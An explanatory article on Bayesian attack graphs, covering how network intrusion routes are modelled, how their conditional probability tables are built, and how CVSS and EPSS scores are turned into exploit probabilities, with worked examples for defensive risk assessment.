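# Bayesian Attack Graphs: Computing the Probability That a Network Is Compromised

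## What is an attack graph, and why add probabilities to it?

An attack graph is a directed graph that shows the steps an intruder could take through a computer network, what each step requires, and what it yields. A Bayesian attack graph adds a probability to each step. Security analysts use the plain graph to find out whether an outsider could reach a sensitive machine. Adding probabilities lets them calculate how likely the outsider is to reach it, compare possible repairs, and revise the estimate when an alarm goes off.

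Attack graphs are built from vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is an attack step that uses one. Scanning tools list the vulnerabilities on each machine, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each from 0 to 10. But it rates each flaw in isolation. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) points out that a severe flaw may be on a machine that an attacker can hardly get to, while a milder one is easy to reach. Intruders also use one machine to attack the next, so the sum of the scores is a poor measure of the security of the whole network.

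### A small network and the routes through it

Homer and colleagues explain their method using a small company network. Singhal and Ou (2011) build up the same network in three stages in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. The network has three subnets, and an external and an internal firewall control the traffic between them. A web server faces the internet. A database server holds the sensitive data and accepts connections only from the web server and from the employees' workstations, which the model treats as a single machine. The workstations can open any outside web page because the external firewall allows all their outbound traffic.

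Each machine has one known vulnerability. A flaw in Apache may let a remote attacker run programs on the web server. A flaw in MySQL could give an attacker administrative access to the database server. A flaw in Internet Explorer lets a malicious web page take over a workstation that opens it.

An attacker on the internet can get to the database in several ways:

- Take over the web server through the Apache flaw, then attack the database from there.
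- Trick an employee into opening a malicious page, take over the workstation through the browser flaw, then attack the database from the workstation.
- Take over the web server, wait for an employee to visit the company's own, now infected, site, and go on from the workstation.

An intruder on a workstation could also attack the web server from inside, which gives the graph a cycle, a path that leads back to its starting node. Every attack route ends with the MySQL flaw.

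In this network's attack graph, a privilege node stands for something the attacker has gained, such as the ability to run programs on a workstation or to send traffic to the database server. An exploit node stands for one attack step. Each step has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can work. For example, the MySQL exploit requires a running database service, the flaw in that service, and network access to it. An exploit node is an AND node because the step requires all of its preconditions. A privilege node is an OR node because any one of the steps that lead to it is enough. For instance, a foothold on either the web server or a workstation gives the attacker network access to the database server.

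A full attack graph also contains nodes for configuration facts, such as firewall rules. Homer and colleagues remove these nodes before calculating anything, because the facts are known to be true. In their graphs, arrows run from cause to effect. In some papers, including Ou, Boyer and McQueen's *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (2006), arrows run from the attacker's goal back to its causes.

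### States of the network, or single facts

Each node in early attack graphs represented much more. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998), a node was a stage of the attack and recorded the machines involved, the attacker's level of access, and the changes made so far. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002), each node held the state of the entire network as a set of true-or-false variables.

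State-based graphs like these are detailed, but they grow combinatorially. Suppose an attacker has ten exploits available, none of which depends on another. Each subset of exploits carried out so far is a separate network state, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states, and the attacker can carry out the ten exploits in 3,628,800 orders. A graph with one node per exploit needs only ten exploit nodes.

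When Ou and colleagues tried Sheyner's tool on a network of only 10 hosts with five vulnerabilities each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Better hardware can handle larger networks, but still only up to a limit. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) used a university computing cluster to build a state-based graph for 150 computers, a fifth of which had a vulnerability. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges, and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

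A logical attack graph avoids the explosion by giving each node a single statement, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server". Ou and colleagues proved that such a graph for *N* machines has a size of order *N*² at most. This is because their most demanding rule applies to pairs of machines (an attacker who controls one machine gains access to whatever it can connect to), and there are about *N*² pairs. They generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on one desktop computer with a gigabyte of memory.

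Monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, makes this possible. Once a fact becomes true it stays true, so the order of independent steps doesn't matter and there is no need to track the state of the whole network. Some attacks fit the assumption badly. Phillips and Swiler describe an intruder who waits for a user to open a remote session, crashes that user's machine and hijacks the session. This attack depends on timing and disables a machine along the way. Ou and colleagues answer that even non-monotonic attacks have their root causes in the configuration, so one can usually treat them as monotonic by ignoring the low-level detail. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) similarly hold, in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, that the assumption is reasonable in most cases, though it does not always apply.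 It seems right for determining whether an intruder can eventually reach the database, but would be less suitable for simulating an attack minute by minute.

### What a generator takes in and puts out

Nobody draws these graphs by hand for a real company. The generator behind the three-subnet example is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) introduced in *MulVAL*. Its inputs are:

- the vulnerabilities that a scanner has found on each machine, and what an attacker can do with them
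- the software and services on each machine
- the traffic that firewalls and routers let through
- the users and their accounts
- a policy that lays down who may access which data

MulVAL applies a fixed set of rules to these facts, written in Datalog, a logic-programming language. One rule covers remote attacks on a service. If a program has a flaw that gives a remote attacker its privileges, the program is listening on a port, and the attacker can send traffic to that port, then the attacker can run code on the machine with the program's privileges. The rules describe general methods of attack, so a newly reported flaw changes the input data but not the rules. MulVAL keeps applying the rules until they produce no new facts. The 2005 version produced a list of policy violations, with an attack trace for each. A year later, Ou and colleagues generated the complete attack graph by making MulVAL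 record every successful application of a rule and joining the records.

The 2005 paper includes a test of MulVAL on a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, and MulVAL found that only one, in a library for handling images, led to a violation of the policy. The other three were in the operating system's kernel and required a local account, and the administrators trusted everybody who had one. They patched the library and delayed patching the kernel, which would have meant rebooting machines that normally ran for months. Plain attack graphs are still useful for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vulnerability can lead to a policy violation. In *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos (2026) stores one in a database where AI agents that test networks for weaknesses can look up routes.

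### From possible to likely

In the three-subnet network, a yes-or-no answer is not much help. All three machines are within the attacker's reach, and an administrator with time for a single patch learns nothing from the graph about which one to choose. The plain graph treats every exploit as certain to work once its preconditions hold, although some exploits are difficult and some employees are careful. Singhal and Ou attach the following exploit probabilities, each of them the chance that one step succeeds once its preconditions hold:

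| Attack step | Main precondition | Result | Exploit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the Apache flaw | Network access to the web server | Control of the web server | 0.2 |
| Lure an employee to a malicious site | A careless employee | Malicious page open in the browser | 0.8 |
| Infect the company's own site | Control of the web server | Malicious page open in the browser | 0.5 |
| Exploit the browser flaw | Malicious page open in the browser | Control of the workstation | 0.9 |
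| Exploit the MySQL flaw | Network access to the database server | Control of the database server | 0.6 |

The three figures for software flaws come from a CVSS rating of how complicated the attack is. The user of the method has to estimate the two about employees' behaviour.

To calculate with these figures, we treat each node as a random variable, a quantity with an uncertain value, which is "true" if the attacker gets that far and "false" otherwise. The figures in the table are conditional probabilities, the chance of one event given that others have happened. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each node is a random variable and has a table of its probabilities conditional on the nodes whose arrows lead into it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values, and so the chance that any particular node is true. A Bayesian attack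 graph is a Bayesian network whose variables are the nodes of an attack graph.

This example is small enough to work out by hand. The attacker takes the web server with probability 0.2. To take the workstation, the attacker needs at least one of the two lures to work, and then the browser exploit. The outside lure fails with probability 0.2. The infected company site requires taking the web server first, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At least one lure therefore works with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The browser exploit succeeds with probability 0.9, so the attacker takes the workstation with probability 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.74.

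To reach the database server, the attacker must first compromise the web server or the workstation. The web server stays uncompromised with probability 0.8. In that case, the attacker can compromise the workstation only through the outside lure, which succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the workstation stays uncompromised with probability 0.28. The probability that both machines stay uncompromised is therefore 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. This leaves a 0.776 chance that the attacker gains network access to the database server, and the probability of compromising the database is 0.776 × 0.6, or about 0.47. Homer and colleagues report the same compromise probabilities: 0.2 for the web server, 0.74 for the workstations and 0.47 for the database.

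The administrator can now compare patches. Patching the web server, the only machine that faces the internet directly, lowers the probability that the database is compromised from 0.47 to just 0.43, while patching the browsers lowers it to 0.12.

### What the number means

Homer and colleagues define the result, here 0.47, as the probability that a dedicated attacker who tries every route in the graph gains the privilege by at least one of them. They also set the probability that anybody attacks the network at all to 1, so 0.47 is the chance of success given that such an attacker makes the attempt, not the chance that somebody will break into the database this year.

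The graph contains no information about how often such attackers turn up. Homer and colleagues allow the 1 to be replaced by a smaller number to account for this. With a 10% chance of an attempt, the figure for the database would drop to 0.047. The model also doesn't represent time. Homer and colleagues acknowledge that an employee is more likely to click on a malicious link over a year than over a week. The 0.8 in the table therefore assumes some unspecified period.

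The attacker's persistence matters little in this network. An attacker who tried only the most promising route, through a malicious page and a workstation, would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.43. In a network with many separate routes of similar difficulty, a dedicated attacker would have a much larger advantage over one who gives up easily, so using the dedicated attacker's probability for both would overstate the danger from the less persistent one.

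### How the two ideas came together

Attack graphs have included probabilities from the start. Phillips and Swiler proposed weighting each edge with a chance of success and searching for the likeliest paths, assuming that the steps were independent. Teams of hired attackers drew the graphs by hand until 2002, when Sheyner's group automated the work with model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations of a stated property. The same year, *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, computed an intruder's chances by treating the graph as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain outcomes. MulVAL then produced graphs compact enough for large networks. In 2005 Liu and Man brought in Bayesian networks to model attack paths and infer which nodes an intruder had probably already taken. In 2008 Frigault and Wang used them to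 combine the scores of individual vulnerabilities into a measure for a whole network. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray followed in 2012 with a framework for reassessing risk while a network is in operation and for choosing countermeasures.

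## How does an attack graph become a Bayesian network?

Most of the work in turning an attack graph into a Bayesian network is writing a conditional probability table for each node. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) defines each part of such a network and works through a small example.

### Choosing the nodes and directing the arrows

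A node in the attack graph is a true-or-false property of the network, such as "the attacker has user access on the local machine". The property can be a privilege, a software flaw or an unsafe setting. An arrow joins two nodes when a single exploit leads directly from the first to the second. If the attacker has to pass through a third node between them, the arrows follow that route instead of joining the two nodes directly.

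The modeller decides how much detail to include. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) models a single computer, where the attacker takes over a user's account and then gains root access (full administrative control). Muñoz-González and colleagues use one node for all of a company's similar users, because compromising a second identical workstation brings the attacker no closer to the database. They acknowledge that this shortcut is unsuitable when the number of captured machines matters, as it does to someone building a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers).

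If the generator draws its arrows backwards from the goal, the modeller has to reverse them. A graph with a cycle, such as the one for the three-subnet network, needs special treatment before standard methods apply.

### Filling in the tables

A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows lead into it. A node with no parents needs only one number, its prior probability. Any other node needs a table with a probability for every combination of its parents' states, which means 1,024 rows for ten parents. That is too many values to estimate sensibly, so modellers estimate one exploit probability per arrow and use a rule to generate the table.

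For an AND node with *n* parents and exploit probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the rule is a product:

Pr(node is true | all parents are true) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>

If any parent is false, the probability is 0. For an OR node, only the parents that are true count. If there are *k* of them, the noisy-OR rule gives:

Pr(node is true | *k* parents are true) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>)

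If no parent is true, the probability is again 0. The product in this formula is the probability that every available exploit fails. *Using Bayesian Networks for Cyber Security Analysis* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an intruder who can access a server's files in two ways, which work with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. Both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so an intruder who can try both succeeds with probability 0.94. The rule is called "noisy" because a true parent makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it.

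Some models add a "leak", a small probability that a node is true even when all its parents are false. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), which deals with small and medium-sized businesses, uses a leak to account for causes missing from its model. The basic attack-graph tables have no leak, so in those models an attacker can get in only by the routes in the graph.

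The AND rule assumes a separate exploit on every arrow. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, an attack on a file server has three preconditions: the attacker controls the web server, the web server can reach the file server, and the file server shares a folder with it. There is only one exploit, so the table has a single 0.8 in the row where all three preconditions hold. Putting 0.8 on each of the three arrows would wrongly give 0.8³, or about 0.51.

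### Factoring the joint distribution

The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of node values. In a Bayesian network it is the product of the tables:

Pr(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>n</sub>) = Pr(*X*<sub>1</sub> | parents of *X*<sub>1</sub>) × … × Pr(*X*<sub>n</sub> | parents of *X*<sub>n</sub>)

This saves a lot of work. Muñoz-González and colleagues convert an attack graph for two servers into a network with seven nodes, whose joint distribution is

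p(A) p(B|A) p(D|A) p(C|A,B) p(E|C) p(F|D,E) p(G|F)

Seven true-or-false nodes have 128 combinations of values, but these seven tables have only 17 rows in total. The probability that one node is true is the sum of the joint probabilities of all the combinations in which it is true.

### A four-node example

Poolsappasit and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an attacker who wants root access to a file-transfer (FTP) server. Node D is the remote attacker and node A is root access. Nodes B and C, which lie between them, are buffer overflows, attacks that send a program more data than it has room for. B targets the FTP software, and C targets the program that handles remote logins.

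The administrator's belief that a remote attack will happen supplies the prior, Pr(D) = 0.7. The exploit probabilities, which come from CVSS ratings, are 0.85 from D to B, 0.70 from D to C, 0.65 from B to A, and 1.00 from C to A. Node A is an OR node, so the noisy-OR rule produces its table:

| B | C | Calculation | Pr(A is true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 − 0.35 × 0 | 1.00 |
| true | false | 1 − 0.35 | 0.65 |
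| false | true | 1 − 0 | 1.00 |
| false | false | no route available | 0 |

The joint distribution is Pr(D) × Pr(B|D) × Pr(C|D) × Pr(A|B,C). It has 16 combinations, but B and C can't be true unless D is, and A can't be true unless B or C is. That leaves three combinations in which the attacker gets root access:

| What the attacker achieves on the way to A | Product of the table entries | Probability |
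|---|---|---|
| Both B and C | 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 1.00 | 0.4165 |
| B only | 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.30 × 0.65 | 0.1160 |
| C only | 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.70 × 1.00 | 0.0735 |

They add up to Pr(A) = 0.606. For the other two nodes, Pr(B) = 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and Pr(C) = 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49.

In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) lower any probability of 1.00 to 0.95, arguing that an exploit that is certain to succeed would mean the attacker had reached the next node without doing anything. Changing the 1.00 between C and A in this way lowers Pr(A) only from 0.606 to 0.595.

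### Probabilities on arrows or on nodes

In the four-node graph, exploits are arrows. In graphs from MulVAL, the generator behind the three-subnet example, each exploit is a node, and the probabilities belong to nodes. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, describe the three kinds of node in this second formalism. Each node *v* has a local probability *p*(*v*):

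- A leaf node has no parents. It stands for a fact such as a firewall rule or a vulnerability, and is true with probability *p*(*v*).
- An AND node, usually an exploit, is true with probability *p*(*v*) if all its parents are true. Otherwise it is false.
- An OR node, usually a privilege, is true with probability *p*(*v*) if at least one parent is true. Otherwise it is false.

In MulVAL's terms, which *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) also uses, the leaves are primitive facts, the AND nodes are derivations and the OR nodes are derived facts.

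This list has no noisy-OR because the AND nodes already account for the chance that each exploit fails. An OR node is therefore as likely to be true with one true parent as with three. We can redraw the four-node example this way by putting an exploit node in the middle of each arrow and giving it the arrow's probability. Node A then becomes an ordinary OR of two exploit nodes, and Pr(A) is still 0.606.

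Matthews and colleagues prove that the AND/OR form is at least as general as what they call a plain graph, in which exploits and conditions alternate. To convert a plain graph, they turn conditions without parents into leaves, other conditions into OR nodes, and exploits into AND nodes. The reverse conversion isn't always possible, because the AND and OR nodes in an AND/OR graph need not alternate.

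A careless choice of layout can change the computed probabilities. Suppose the three-subnet network is redrawn with one arrow to the database from the web server and another from the workstation, each labelled with the MySQL exploit's probability of 0.6. Noisy-OR then gives an attacker who holds both machines a 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 chance of taking the database, because it treats one flaw as two independent chances. This raises the database's compromise probability from 0.47 to 0.50. In the MulVAL graph, both machines lead to a single node for network access and then to a single exploit node, so the attacker's chance stays at 0.6 even with both machines. An arrow-based graph can also keep it at 0.6 if it includes a node for network access.

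### Moving all the chance to the leaves

Matthews and colleagues confine the uncertainty to the leaves. They give each AND node with a local probability below 1 an extra parent, a new leaf that is true with that probability. The AND node then becomes deterministic and is true exactly when all its parents are. An OR node with a local probability below 1 becomes a plain OR, and its result feeds into a new AND node together with a new leaf for its local probability.

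Every internal table then contains only zeros and ones, so the random values of the leaves determine every other node. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel, 2021) explains that one simulated attack is one setting of the leaves. In the four-node example, one leaf determines whether there is an attacker, and each exploit has a leaf that determines whether it works (the exploit from C to A always does). If there is an attacker, the exploits from D to B and from B to A work, and the one from D to C fails, the attacker gets root access. The probability of that setting is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.116, the same as in the "B only" row above.

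On this reading, whether each exploit works is decided at random only once per attack, so even an attacker who tries every route cannot retry an exploit that has failed. If an intruder could realistically make fifty attempts, the exploit probability has to be the chance that at least one of them works.

### What probability should the starting node have?

Researchers disagree about whether the starting node, D, should have a probability such as 0.7. Poolsappasit and colleagues treat the starting node as a random variable and let the administrator choose its prior. Muñoz-González and colleagues set its probability to 1. They argue that the node represents an attacker's control of the attacker's own computer, which is certain, so it isn't a random variable.

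The choice of prior changes what the results mean. With a prior of 0.7, Pr(A) = 0.606 is the chance that a remote attack takes place and succeeds, while a prior of 1 raises Pr(A) to 0.866, the chance that an attacker who makes the attempt succeeds. If there is one starting node and no leak, changing the prior scales every other node's probability by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which machine looks most exposed or which patch helps most.

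The disagreement matters once evidence arrives. Suppose the administrator learns for certain that the attacker has achieved C. Under the 0.7 prior, there must now be an attacker, so Pr(D) rises to 1 and Pr(B) from 0.595 to 0.85, although nothing suggests that the attacker has touched the FTP software. With the prior fixed at 1, Pr(B) stays at 0.85. Muñoz-González and colleagues show the same effect in their seven-node network and call it misleading, because an administrator may read the rise as a sign that the attacker is taking that route. They also object that a prior meant to reflect attackers' capabilities can only describe a subjective average of very different people.

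The arithmetic behind the rise is correct. If 0.7 expresses doubt about whether anybody is attacking, then proof of an attack should raise every node's probability of compromise. But this doesn't help someone trace the intruder, because related and unrelated nodes rise together. A prior of 1 seems better for comparing patches in advance, because it is simpler and nobody has to guess how likely an attack is. Its drawback on a live network is that it rules out the possibility that an alarm is false and nobody is attacking.

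Xie and colleagues handle a live network differently. They give selected exploits an extra parent, an "attack action node", which is true if somebody is carrying out that attack. If it is false, the exploit can't succeed, whatever the other preconditions. This separates whether an attacker will try from whether the attempt will work, which a single 0.8 in a table would mix together. It also changes the meaning of the graph, in their words, from "what could happen" to "what has happened". Each selected exploit gets its own action node because an attacker may choose one route and ignore the rest. The administrator therefore has more priors to set.

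Muñoz-González and colleagues also suggest splitting the starting node into one copy for each initial route, which removes some loops and speeds up the calculation. If the prior is 1, the split doesn't change any other probability. They also recommend it for lower priors, where it does change the results. For example, if B and C each have their own starting node with a prior of 0.7, Pr(A) rises from 0.606 to 0.687, because the model now allows an attacker to be present on one route and absent from the other.

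### What the standard model assumes

Besides monotonicity, the usual model relies on several simplifications, which Muñoz-González and colleagues set out in their 2015 and 2016 papers:

- Exploits are independent. Using a flaw on one machine doesn't change the chance of using the same flaw on another. If two machines share a flaw with an exploit probability of 0.5, the model gives the attacker a 0.75 chance of taking at least one. If an exploit that works on one machine always works on the other, the true figure is 0.5.
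- Exploit probabilities stay constant during an attack, so the attacker doesn't improve with practice. The 2016 paper argues that the real values change over days or weeks, and that it is better to recompute the model occasionally than to build time into it.
- All attackers have the same skills and preferences. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest keeping a separate set of exploit probabilities for each type of attacker.
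- The network doesn't change during the analysis. A patch is easy to include, by setting an exploit probability to zero, but a new machine or a newly discovered flaw requires a new graph.
- There are no zero-days (flaws still unknown to the defender or vendor), no malicious insiders and no deception of staff. An extra route for each is easy to draw, but its probability is hard to estimate. The three-subnet example already departs from this assumption, since one of its steps lures an employee to a malicious site.

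Leaving out zero-days and insiders makes a compromise look less likely than it is. Assuming that exploits succeed independently can make it look either more or less likely. If the same attackers tend to succeed or fail at everything, the model overstates how much an attacker gains from having several alternative exploits and understates the chance of completing a long chain of them.

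## Where do the exploit probabilities come from?

The compromise probabilities so far all depend on a few exploit probabilities, such as the 0.6 for the MySQL flaw. Measuring one directly would require watching many attackers of known skill try the same exploit on similar machines. Homer and colleagues call such figures "virtually impossible to obtain" and use estimates instead. Most modellers derive their estimates from CVSS, the severity rating. Some newer work uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily forecast of which flaws attackers will exploit, but neither system estimates the exploit probability itself.

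### Three recipes based on CVSS

CVSS describes each flaw with a set of metrics. In version 2, three of them concern how easy the flaw is to exploit. NIST's *CVSS v2.0 Equations* gives each possible value a weight:

- Access vector: 1 if the attacker can work from anywhere on the network, 0.646 if only from the local network, 0.395 if the attack requires local access to the machine.
- Access complexity: 0.71 if low, 0.61 if medium, 0.35 if high.
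- Authentication: 0.704 if the attacker needs no login, 0.56 for one login, 0.45 for several.

The exploitability subscore is 20 times the product of the three weights, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 10. Other metrics describe the damage an exploit causes.

Poolsappasit and colleagues multiply the three weights together and double the result. For a remote, low-complexity flaw that needs no login, this gives 2 × 1 × 0.71 × 0.704 = 0.99968, so the exploit is practically certain to work. Muñoz-González and colleagues divide the exploitability subscore by 10. That is the same calculation, except that they lower a result of 1.0 to 0.95. Homer and colleagues look only at complexity, and turn low, medium and high into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The three recipes compare as follows:

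| Flaw, as rated in version 2 | 2 × weights | Subscore ÷ 10, at most 0.95 | Complexity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, low complexity, no login | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Remote, medium complexity, no login | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| Remote, high complexity, no login | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Remote, low complexity, one login | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Local, low complexity, no login | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.9 |

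The widest gap is in the last row. An attack graph already has a node for a foothold on the machine as a precondition, so multiplying by 0.395 because the attack is local counts that requirement twice. A login requirement is also counted twice if the graph has a node for the account.

Homer and colleagues avoid this double counting, but they picked their three values by hand, giving harder exploits lower probabilities. They call this a simple scheme for experiments and say that the attacker's skill and resources also matter. For steps that CVSS doesn't cover, such as luring an employee to a malicious page, they suggest that a risk-analysis tool could ask the administrator multiple-choice questions about how users behave, then convert the answers into probabilities.

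### The recipes under newer versions of CVSS

Version 2 dates from 2007. Version 3.0 replaced it in 2015 and version 3.1 followed in 2019, with the same equation for the base score. A metric for the privileges an attacker needs took the place of authentication, and a new one recorded whether a user has to do something, such as open a page. According to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the exploitability subscore is now

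8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), lists the weights. For the easiest possible flaw they are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give the maximum exploitability subscore of 3.89. The maximum is this low because the base score adds the subscore to an impact subscore of up to about 6.

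Dividing by 10 now gives 0.39 for a flaw whose exploitation was close to certain under version 2. The doubling recipe can give values that are too high. With the new privileges metric in place of authentication, it gives 2 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 1.11, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. The complexity recipe still works, but it loses its middle value because version 3.1 only has low and high. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite version 3 in their paper, but the 1.0 that they lower to 0.95 must have come from version 2 scores.

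The next table shows how these differences affect the results for the three-subnet network. It applies each recipe but keeps the two estimates of employees' behaviour, on the assumption that the attacker can exploit all three flaws over the network without logging in. Under version 3.1, the MySQL flaw counts as low complexity and the browser flaw counts as needing a user's action.

| Recipe | Apache | MySQL | Browser | Database compromised | After patching the web server | After patching the browsers |
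|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 2 × weights, version 2 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Subscore ÷ 10, version 2 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Subscore ÷ 10, version 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The probability that the database is compromised ranges from 0.15 to 0.77. Patching the browsers is clearly better in the first three rows, but the two patches are about equally good in the last row. One reason is that version 3.1 gives the browser flaw a lower score because a user must open the page, even though the graph already includes a separate step for that.

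An analyst could divide the version 3.1 subscore by 3.89 instead of 10, which would bring the probability for the easiest flaws back to 1.0. But the analyst would then just be assuming that attempts to exploit those flaws always succeed.

CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023, has no exploitability product to convert. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS, describes the scoring method in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification. The developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity, then used experts' comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe. A lookup table gives each set a score, and scores within a set are interpolated.

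The method based on attack complexity could still work with CVSS version 4.0, which still rates complexity as low or high. However, it would leave out attack requirements, a new metric that the specification groups with complexity when it sorts vulnerabilities into sets.

### Severity is not likelihood

All three recipes assume that the CVSS weights are related to how often attacks succeed. Mell and colleagues describe where the version 3 weights came from. The group in charge of CVSS labelled a set of real vulnerabilities with one of five levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores would match the labels. Neither step involved counting successful and failed attacks. The specification doesn't explain why the constants have the values they do.

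Mell and colleagues also tested how well the equation reflects expert opinion about severity. Twelve experts from the group compared 66 combinations of metric values, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. On average, the official scores were only 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgement. CVSS scores therefore closely match what the system's maintainers think about severity. This supports using the scores to rank flaws by severity, but it gives no reason to read 8.0 as an 80% probability.

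Some modellers use the overall score anyway. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation*, from October 2026, divides it by 10 to get the exploit probability. The paper describes this as "not ideal", because the two quantities are not linearly related, but good enough for simulations. That seems fair for a study that assigns scores to machines at random to compare how botnets spread. It would be a poor choice for a real network, because the overall score includes the damage an exploit would do. For example, two flaws are equally easy to exploit if both can be attacked remotely, with low complexity and no login. Under version 2, one that gives complete control of the machine scores 10.0, and one that leaks only some information scores 5.0. Dividing by 10 makes the first exploit twice as likely to succeed only because it does more harm.

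Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that CVSS is not meant to estimate the chance of exploitation. They prefer the exploitability subscore because it is at least meant to measure how hard a vulnerability is to exploit. They also argue that the exact values matter less than the differences between them, since administrators use the results to set priorities. This argument calls for caution, because changing the CVSS version erased the difference between two patches in the last row of the network table.

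### Does a high CVSS score predict exploitation?

Researchers can check whether attackers at least prefer the flaws that CVSS rates highly. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, used a method from medicine. A researcher studying whether smoking causes cancer can compare smoking rates between people who have cancer and similar people who don't. In Allodi and Massacci's study, the cases are flaws that attackers have exploited in the wild, and a high CVSS score is one of the suspected risk factors. The method also estimates how much risk a defender removes by acting on each factor.

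An earlier version of the work, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), concludes that fixing a flaw just because its score is high brings "negligible risk reduction". Published proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an exploit is possible, was a somewhat better reason to act. The best reason was an exploit on the black market, and the paper compares the benefit of responding to one to that of wearing a seat belt. According to the paper, the industry also lacks a measure with high specificity, meaning one that reliably identifies the flaws nobody needs to worry about. Too many of the flaws that attackers ignore have high scores.

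The individual metrics may be more useful than the score. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) uses them to build a different measure, based on the trade-off between how much an exploit achieves and how hard it is. Patching according to that measure reduced risk at least as much as the best current practice, with only about half as many flaws to patch.

FIRST says that the CVSS base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Public databases typically publish only the base score, so FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) leaves it to each user to add information about current threats and the local environment. If a user adds nothing about threats, version 4.0 assumes the worst case, that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk*, a blog post from the security-ratings company Bitsight, disagrees with FIRST and calls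 CVSS a measure of risk, "though a noisy one". The two views are still close, because a noisy measure can help to sort a long list of patches and yet be useless as a probability.

### EPSS: a forecast of exploitation

EPSS, which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each publicly listed flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on exploitation attempts that security companies have detected produces new scores every day. Its inputs include the product's vendor, the flaw's age and description, its CVSS metrics, and whether exploit code is public. Version 4 came out in March 2025.

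FIRST tested version 3 of EPSS on 139,473 flaws, using the scores of 1 October 2023 and the attacks detected over the following 30 days. Attackers targeted 3,852 of the flaws. Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant patching 57% of all the flaws, and would have covered 82% of those attacked. Patching every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 0.1 would have meant patching 2.7% of all the flaws, and would have covered 63% of those attacked. Attackers targeted 4% of the flaws that met the CVSS threshold and 65% of those that met the EPSS threshold.

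EPSS is clearly the better predictor of where attacks will happen. These figures show that it does well at separating the flaws that are attacked from those that aren't, but a Bayesian attack graph also needs calibrated probabilities. If a score of 0.05 is used in a probability table, about 5% of the flaws with that score should come under attack, and a comparison of patching rules doesn't test that.

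### Adding up the months

An EPSS score covers only the next 30 days. In 2025 NIST proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. In its simplest form, with one score *e* for each 30-day period, the formula is

LEV = 1 − (1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *e*<sub>n</sub>)

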